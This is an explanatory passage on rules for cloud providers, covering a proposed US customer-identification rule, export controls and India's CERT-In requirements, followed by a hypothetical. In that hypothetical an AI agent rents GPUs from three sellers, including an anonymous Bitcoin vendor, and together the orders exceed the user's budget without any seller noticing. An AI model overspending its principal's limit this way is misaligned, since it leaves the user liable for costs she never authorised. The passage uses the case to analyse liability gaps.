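A rule for cloud providers could cover jobs far below these thresholds. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that the providers' foreign resellers would have to do the same. Providers would also have to report transactions they knew could let a foreign person train a large model capable of supporting malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

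The rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal relied on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025. Many cloud companies check customers anyway, to prevent fraud and comply with sanctions.

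US export controls can apply to running AI models as well as training them. In May 2025 guidance, reported by Kharon, the government warned that cloud services used for either purpose for companies headquartered in China may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that sees only an automated order for eight GPUs may know very little about what they will be used for.

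India has a broader rule, which isn't limited to foreign customers or AI training. Since 2022, its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required cloud and virtual-server providers to keep customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, along with their reasons for hiring the service.

### One job from three providers

Suppose a user in San Francisco asks an agent on her laptop to fine-tune an open-weight model for no more than $3,000. The agent rents eight H100s for 100 hours from each of three sellers: an American cloud company, an Indian one, and a small firm that accepts Bitcoin and doesn't ask for customers' names. At $3 per GPU-hour, each order costs $2,400, which is below her limit, but together they cost $7,200.

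| Rule | Whom it reaches | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| California's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | The user | She probably owes the American company $2,400 |
| Ninth Circuit's reading of computer-access law | The user | She, not the agent's developer, probably accessed the sellers' computers |
| Proposed US identification rule | The American company | None, even if it took effect, because she isn't a foreign customer |
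| US export controls | The American company | Probably none, unless it knows of a prohibited use |
| India's identification rule | The Indian company | It must record her details and her reason for renting |
| EU and California training thresholds | The model's developer | None, because the job is far too small |
| A-corp proposal | The agent's company, its owner and all three sellers | Every seller would have to check the agent's registration |

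If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the three orders provide about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The EU threshold is nearly 3,000 times that amount, and California's is nearly 30,000 times.

Which law governs the Indian order depends on that company's terms. The Bitcoin seller already has its money and doesn't know whom it served, so the user would have little chance of a refund. She could still claim the extra $4,200 from the company that supplied the agent. The outcome would depend on the contract and on law that courts have hardly begun to apply to agents.

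None of the sellers can tell that the agent has exceeded her budget, because each sees only a third of the spending. The Indian company would have her name on file, but it wouldn't have to record that an agent placed the order.
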